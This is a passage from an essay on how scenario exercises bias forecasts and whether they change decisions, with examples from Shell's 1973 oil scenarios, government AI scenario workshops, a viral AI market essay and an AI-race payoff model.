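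In separate exercises, Tetlock had experts break broad possibilities down into more specific scenarios and judge how likely each was. Some experts found so many scenarios believable that their probabilities added up to far more than one, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes because they draw on many ideas, were more prone to this error than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their willingness to take each new story seriously made their probabilities too high in these exercises. Hedgehogs could more easily dismiss a story that didn't fit their theory.

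The same problem can easily arise with the ministry's question. An official thinks there is a 30% chance that claims offices will be overloaded by 2030 and a 70% chance that they will cope. A workshop then splits the overload into six mutually exclusive scenarios, such as one that begins with layoffs at banks and another that begins with freelancers losing clients. Each seems fairly plausible, so she gives each 10%. Her estimates for overload now add up to 60%, which brings her total to 130% when added to the 70% chance that the offices cope.

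She could divide everything by 1.3 to bring the total back to 100%, but that would raise the chance of an overload from 30% before the workshop to about 46% (60 ÷ 130), when she may have learned only that an overload can be described in six ways. If the participants had instead written six stories about offices that coped, her estimate of the chance of an overload would have been too low.

Contrasting scenarios can also distort estimates of what would happen within each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming a best or worst case. Their forecasts were more extreme when they had also seen the opposite scenario. For example, people who were assuming a boom predicted a bigger one after reading about a slump. The slump should have made no difference, because they were asked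 only what would happen in a boom.

This matters for any two-by-two grid or set of contrasting futures. A ministry analyst who would expect 40,000 claims a week under fast displacement might say 50,000 after reading about slow displacement, and the ministry might then buy a bigger system than it needs. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* describes an experiment on a similar decision, in which people forecast demand for a product and chose how much of it to make. Giving people scenarios as well as past sales figures could make both their forecasts and their production decisions worse than giving them the figures alone.

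### "Plausible" turns out to mean "probable"

The Oxford method asks for futures that are "plausible, not probable", on the view that thinking about probability would keep people too close to the past. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word "plausible" helps people move further from it. Participants looked at diagrams of forces that could affect either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market. They then gave a low and a high extreme for an outcome, such as the number of deaths. The researchers asked some people for extremes that were still probable, some for plausible ones and others for surprising ones.

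The values given by the "probable" and "plausible" groups didn't differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis showed that people understood the two words in much the same way. The "surprising" group gave more extreme values. The number and complexity of the forces in the diagram made no difference.

This finding weakens one argument for leaving probabilities out of a workshop, since people who avoid the word may still be thinking about probability. It doesn't affect the argument that ranking futures by likelihood can end a useful discussion too soon. The finding may also help explain why the British capability scale, whose limits were meant to be plausible, went out of date so quickly. Asking for a surprising extreme could have widened the scale. However, Derbyshire and colleagues tested only how widely people's answers spread, and a wider spread isn't necessarily closer to what happens.

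### From freight and fisheries to AI

None of these experiments used a scenario about AI, so applying their results to readers of *AI 2027* or players of Robot Insurgency takes some guesswork. The effects could be stronger there, because people have no record of superhuman AI to check a story against. They could also be weaker, because many readers already hold firm views about AI, and the most confident freight planners changed their judgements least. In their 2026 review of the field, Chermack and colleagues still treat measuring how scenarios affect people's thinking as work for future research.

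A useful experiment would randomly assign a few hundred officials to read a story about AI with dated events, a plain list of the same claims and reasons, or a text about something else. Right after reading and again a month later, each official would estimate the chance that AI automates AI research by the end of 2028. If the story raised estimates more than the list did, the narrative would be responsible, since the arguments were the same. Comparing people who chose to read *AI 2027* with those who did not would not show this, because the people who chose it were probably already more worried about AI.

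Researchers should also ask officials in the same experiment what they would do, because a story can raise their estimate of the probability of a crisis from 10% to 20% without making them better prepared.

### Precautions

The best-tested precaution is to have people estimate the parts of a story separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Small changes to the questions greatly reduced the number who gave the second group a higher percentage than the first:

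| How the questions were put | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that wording of this kind makes many such biases disappear. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this experiment the error became much rarer but didn't vanish. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success reducing the error in a problem about a fictional woman called Linda, where even a clear argument or the offer of a bet did little to help.

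The ministry can still use the method. It can ask officials to picture 100 versions of 2030 and say in how many the banks stop hiring junior staff, in how many the offices are overloaded, and in how many both happen. The last number can't exceed either of the others. Possible futures are harder to picture than men in a survey, so the effect may be smaller.

Officials should write down their estimates before they read a scenario or play a role. If someone's estimate then rises from 10% to 25%, a colleague can ask which fact or argument changed it. Without the earlier estimate, the change may go unnoticed.

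When a workshop assigns probabilities to several futures, the list should include "something else", and the probabilities should total 100%. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, taught this rule in its scenario training, along with exploring assumptions and considering best and worst cases. Collins says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, but counts the project's training, which took less than an hour a year, as a rare exception. The ministry should also compare the total for its six overload scenarios with an estimate of overload made before the split. If the two disagree, dividing by 1.3 won't show which is right, so the officials have to review their reasons.

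A separate group should estimate what would happen in each future before seeing the opposite one, to avoid the contrast effect. The groups should then meet before anyone makes a decision. In the freight workshops, experts who spent just a morning on one scenario moved towards whatever suited it, so an official who has worked through only the crash scenario shouldn't set the budget.

Very confident people are the hardest to help. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios for experienced executives may need a lot of detail and strong arguments for how and why events would unfold. But added detail also made people judge an invasion and a diplomatic break together more likely than the break alone. The ministry can reduce this risk by adding evidence for the steps in its scenario, such as hiring figures from banks that already use AI, and leaving out the troubled minister and the dramatic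 phone call. It can also ask a confident official, before she reads anything, what level of claims would change her mind.

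## Whether scenario exercises have changed decisions

An official whose estimate moves in an experiment may still make the same decision at work. Most accounts of what happens at work come from people who ran an exercise or took part in one, and they often run four claims together: that people read the scenario, that they liked it, that it changed a decision, and that the decision turned out better. The labour ministry would need different evidence for each:

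| Claim | Evidence at the labour ministry |
|---|---|
| People read the scenario | The minister's office refers to it in a memo |
| They liked it | Nine out of ten participants call the workshop useful |
| It changed a decision | The draft budget had no new claims system before the workshop and had one afterwards, and nothing else explains the change |
| The decision turned out better | The new system pays people sooner than the old one would have, by enough to justify its cost |

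Supporting the third claim requires knowing what the ministry would have done without the workshop. The fourth claim also depends on what would have happened without it.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut supplies in response to Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Shell (2013) writes in its own history that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". In *Ghost in a Shell*, a study based on Shell's scenario archive, Andersson (2021) reports that Wack claimed his 1972 scenarios had allowed the company to foresee the price rise.

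Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, used Wack's papers and British government records to reconstruct what the planners did. In June 1971 Wack presented three futures for oil to his fellow executives, one of them a crisis, and hardly anyone reacted. He and his colleague Ted Newland then spent four or five days at a French monastery deliberately frustrating Shell's senior executives, hoping they would accept the scenarios once the tension broke. The executives were most interested in the crisis scenario. In September 1972 Wack warned senior management of a "major discontinuity" in the oil market, which he expected around 1975.

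So Shell's planners saw a crisis coming, though they expected it about two years later than it came. Madureira (2014), in *Waiting for the Energy Crisis*, asks whether anyone came close to anticipating the shock, and pays tribute to Wack and Newland but also to the American diplomat James Akins. BP and other oil companies also issued warnings.

Historians disagree about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Turnbull cites Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that they affected the company's operations and regards the method as more a product of business schools than business history. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that Wack's work influenced the company. Shell bought into coal mines and nuclear businesses and spent more on exploration, which helped it find the Brent oil field in the North Sea.

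Shell began to diversify in 1967, after an early warning from Newland, and found the Brent oil field in 1971, so these investments can't be a result of the scenarios Wack presented to management in September 1972. But Newland's study imitated Kahn's methods, so thinking about the future may well have influenced them.

Showing that Shell's decisions turned out better is even harder. Andersson notes that oil companies in general made spectacular profits from the price rise, so Shell's good results after 1973 are weak evidence that its planning helped. She also describes how, in 1974, Shell's planners began interviewing managers to help them get over their "regret of lost circumstances and hurt" and look for oil outside the producers' cartel. This suggests that the company had not already adjusted, although managers could have been prepared for the shock and still have missed the way things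 were.

Many of the people who made the story famous also had a stake in it. In the 1980s Wack, Peter Schwartz and another former colleague founded the Global Business Network, which trained executives in the method. Economic historians paid by Shell wrote the official company history. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, draws on fifty years of experience with Shell and other organisations, and concludes that scenarios can help highlight opportunities and challenges. Insiders know things that archives don't contain, but few can say what their company would have done without the scenarios.

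Even if every part of Shell's account were true, it would be one case, and people remember it because it went well. Suppose 40 large companies had each written a set of scenarios around 1970, none of which affected any decision, and each set had a 5% chance of closely matching some later shock. The chance that at least one company would have a story like Shell's is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

To find out whether scenario exercises work in general, researchers would also have to count the companies whose scenarios matched no later event, and the companies that ignored a scenario that did match a later shock.

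### A warning that reached Downing Street

The British government of the time comes close to the second kind. Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director, ran a policy unit for the prime minister, Edward Heath. According to Turnbull, Rothschild and a senior Shell executive met Heath on 5 October 1971 and warned him of a world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years. In November, Rothschild wrote a briefing that recommended more coal and nuclear power and faster development of North Sea oil. Heath thought the briefing would confuse ministers and shelved it.

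Rothschild's unit tried again in May 1973, when oil cost $2.20 a barrel. Its report gave three scenarios, in which the price rose to $3.75, $6 or $9, while the Department of Trade and Industry expected it to fall. The embargo began five months later. The price rose fourfold, which from $2.20 would be $8.80, close to the highest scenario. Heath had noticed the disagreement and called a private briefing about it, and one of Rothschild's staff was already studying how to save energy. But the crisis was well under way when a Shell planner came to Whitehall that December to present the company's remedies, and he recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

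The prime minister had read about the danger and taken it seriously enough to ask for more work. That work had some influence on later energy policy, in Turnbull's view, but it came too late to protect Britain in 1973. Part of the trouble was that the first warning was of a crisis at least ten years away, so a minister could reasonably deal with something else first.

### Governments and AI scenarios

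The British government says departments have used its 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policy. But a stress test can leave a policy unchanged, either because the policy is sound or because there is no money to fix it. To show that a decision changed, a department would have to name the policy and publish its text from before and after the test.

The UK government hopes its five 2026 AI scenarios will support "more robust" policy (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Auditors will find it hard to judge from results alone whether they did. Even if a policy is robust, some other policy will usually have done better in the future that arrives, so an auditor in 2030 who compares each choice with the best one in hindsight would count nearly every robust policy as a mistake.

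In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss five scenarios for 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios* pairs each with a danger and a response:

| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
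|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse of AI | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced but falls short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to ensure that it serves humanity |
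| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building them |

The more specific recommendations include limits on AI models that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and safeguards against a chief executive or political leader taking sole control of AI. Another is for governments to decide where to restrict the use of AI, possibly including nuclear missile launches and personal companionship. The most drastic is to stop all development of AGI or superintelligence worldwide until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

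It is unclear how much of this came from the day in Ottawa. The organisers chose scenarios that would draw attention to neglected risks, and three of the five contain a superintelligence. They sent participants a background paper beforehand and based the key messages on existing literature as well as the discussion. A recommendation to prepare for superintelligence within five years therefore partly repeats what the organisers put in. If they had asked participants for their recommendations before sending the paper, readers could see what the exercise added.

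Any follow-up would also be hard to trace, because the workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. If a Canadian department later tightened its rules on AI in weapons, outsiders could not tell whether one of its officials had got the idea in Ottawa. The organisers call their findings preliminary and want more detailed scenario work, so the exercise may have been meant mainly to start a discussion.

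US Vice President JD Vance is probably the best-known reader of *AI 2027* in government. He said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that he had read it. In the same interview, he was unsure whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, because China might not pause too. *AI 2027* centres on this dilemma, but the concern is common in Washington, and he could easily have had it before reading the scenario. The Canadian publication lists *AI 2027* as an example of a scenario study, but the published version can't have shaped the Ottawa workshop, which took place about a week before *AI 2027* came out.

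### What researchers check

Academic studies might be expected to follow up more carefully than governments do. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched ten years of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. More than a third were about AI. They sorted the papers by main aim:

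| Aim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what users and other affected people need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people perceive a new technology | 5 |

Most of these aims can be met by the end of the study. Researchers who want to know how older people would like a voice assistant to give medical advice can describe one, ask them and publish the answers, without waiting to see whether a manufacturer acts on them. Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote the scenarios, who evaluated them and how much power participants had, but not whether anyone later made a different decision. Their review therefore doesn't show how many of the 59 studies changed a decision, or how many checked whether they had.

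The "evaluation" they recorded was mostly of the scenarios or the technology in them. In one study, a participant who had tried a scenario-based process for finding harms from AI asked, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?", and predicted that customers would love it. This is good evidence that the participant liked the process, but not that it changed any decisions. To check that, a researcher could go back a year later and ask which products the company had changed.

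Participants had authority over the outcome in only five of the 59 papers. These may be the easiest cases to follow up, since the people who imagined a future could also act on it. In 21 papers, researchers only consulted participants, for example by asking them to rank options, so someone else had to read the paper and decide whether to act.

### A market reads a scenario

A scenario can also change the world it describes. On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the plot in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Software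 companies also default, because their customers can build their own programs. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Shares in several companies that the essay mentions fell when the stock market opened on Monday. American Express, DoorDash, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%, and Visa, Mastercard and Uber at least 4%, The Edge Singapore reported. The S&P 500 lost 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

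The market's fall also had other causes. President Trump had just increased his newest tariffs, which WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) mentioned first in explaining the fall. IBM had the day's most dramatic loss, 13%, but the trade publication DIGIT linked it to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM mainframes run. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that frightened some American listeners. Even he wrote only that the essay "may have played a role", since daily market movements are always hard to explain.

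Shares in the companies named in the essay fell further than the market as a whole. But Citrini and Shah picked companies that AI might harm, and any bad news about AI would probably have hurt those most. A better test would pair each company with a similar one that the essay left out, such as another payments firm, and compare how far their shares fell that day.

Some investors almost certainly sold because of the essay, a rare case of a scenario about AI changing decisions within hours. That doesn't show they were right to sell. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* polled economists on a claim drawn from the scenario, that AI would reduce the stock market value of firms with many office workers even if it brought a productivity boom. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain.

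The fall in share prices could have made the story more accurate. If lenders refuse to renew software companies' loans because they have read that the companies will default, some of them will default, even if AI hasn't taken any of their customers. Executives whose share price has dropped may also cut staff sooner to reassure investors. But a 1% loss is very small next to the 38% in the essay, and nothing suggests that it led to such defaults or layoffs.

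The publicity also brought criticism. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. The firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and that replacing office workers on a large scale would increase demand for computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. Axios questioned the assumption that Washington would do little about mass unemployment. A widely read warning is also more likely to undermine that assumption than any other, because officials who take the essay seriously may prepare the response it leaves out.

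### Scenarios about an AI race

Scenarios in which the United States and China race to build AI face a more serious criticism. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous in itself, because it may encourage governments to start one and neglect safety. Defenders usually reply that a frightening scenario can also prevent what it describes. Whether a scenario encourages racing depends on which of its readers' beliefs it changes.

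Suppose a government can race or go slowly and doesn't know which its rival will choose. The payoffs are invented:

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 10 | −10 |
| Race | 6 | −2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival races. Going slowly yields 10 − 20*q* on average and racing yields 6 − 8*q*, so going slowly is better when *q* is below one third. A government that puts *q* at 25% will go slowly. If officials then read a convincing story in which the rival builds a huge data centre and steals a model, they may raise *q* to 40%, which makes racing the better choice. The rival reads about their decision and then has a reason to race too.

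But the same story might persuade officials that a race would end in disaster for both sides. If that lowers the payoff when both race from −2 to −8, racing yields 6 − 14*q*, and going slowly is better as long as *q* is below two thirds. At 40%, the government goes slowly after all. *AI 2027* pushes readers in both directions, because China is only months behind and everyone dies in the ending where the race continues. Its effect could therefore depend on whether a reader remembers the stolen model or that ending.

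After watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of more missiles and supporters of arms control could each claim that the film had helped their cause.

Shell's planners wanted their scenarios to change events too. They hoped governments would save energy, which would weaken the oil producers' cartel and make nationalising oil companies less tempting. Andersson calls such scenarios "tools of influence". Readers therefore have reason to ask what a scenario's writers want them to do, though a company can have selfish reasons for giving a correct warning.

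A successful warning may look like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose the labour ministry reads a story about overloaded claims offices, hires 500 people, and has no overload in 2030. If 40,000 claims a week arrived and the offices coped, the warning was right and the new staff probably prevented an overload. If only 8,000 arrived, the offices would have coped without the new staff. To tell which happened, the ministry has to record the number of claims as well as the waiting times.

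### Putting a price on an AI disaster

Some scenario exercises produce numerical estimates that others can check. American insurers have had to estimate for years what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government should require such estimates for the most severe AI risks.

Such estimates would have an advantage over a list of recommendations. If three insurers receive the same scenario, say an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and payment systems for a week, and their estimates are $2 billion, $5 billion and $60 billion, they disagree about something specific. One may have assumed that its policies exclude such attacks. Regulators can ask why the estimates differ. They can also check later whether the insurers changed their premiums, reserves or contract wording, because these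 decisions leave dated records.

A price depends on the probability of an attack as well as its cost. If an attack would cost $50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $500 million a year. At 0.1%, it is $50 million. The exercise would narrow the disagreement about cost but leave the probability as uncertain as before. Insurers would also count only the losses their contracts cover. If they responded by excluding AI disasters from their policies, their estimated losses would fall while the harm to everyone else stayed the same. A government would therefore need a separate estimate of uninsured losses, such as the benefits it would have to pay to people whose employers had closed.

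### Records that would settle the question

For anyone to judge later whether an exercise had an effect, its organisers have to start keeping records before it begins. The labour ministry would need to write down:

- the decision it faces, the date by which it has to decide, and what it intends to do if the workshop doesn't take place
- each participant's own recommendation and probability estimates, before they see any background paper and again afterwards
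- the exact scenarios and briefing papers that participants received
- the final decision, who made it and why, with anything else that could have changed it, such as an election or a new budget limit
- what happened by a date chosen in advance, including the number of claims and how long people waited for payment

Participants should write part of the record of how an exercise affected decisions, and they should do it at the time. In one of the studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, forms for documenting AI models led developers to think about the ethics of their decisions, but the developers recorded only the decisions they considered ethical. A planner who writes up a workshop a year later may be just as selective without meaning to be.

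Before-and-after records still can't show whether the ministry would have changed its mind anyway. If it has 20 regional offices, it could pick ten at random for a workshop in March, compare staffing plans across all 20 in August, and hold the workshop in the other ten in September. If seven of the first ten had changed their plans by August and four of the others had, news about AI could account for four changes in each group, and the workshop for roughly the other three in the first. With so few offices, the difference could easily be due to chance, so ministries in several countries would have to run the same comparison and combine the results. They would also have to publish results from workshops that changed nothing, or researchers would see only success stories like Shell's.

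Judging whether the decisions were better requires even more cases. The claims system discussed earlier cost €20 million and saved €200 million if displacement was fast. Suppose 20 ministries each face an independent 25% chance of fast displacement, and all buy the system. About 15 will have spent the money for nothing, but the other five will save €1 billion between them, against a total cost of €400 million. Someone who looked at only one ministry would probably conclude that its workshop had led to a bad decision.

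Security agencies can't publish much of this, but they could give sealed, dated copies to a national auditor. The auditor could open them after five years and report how many exercises had changed a decision, without revealing the decisions.
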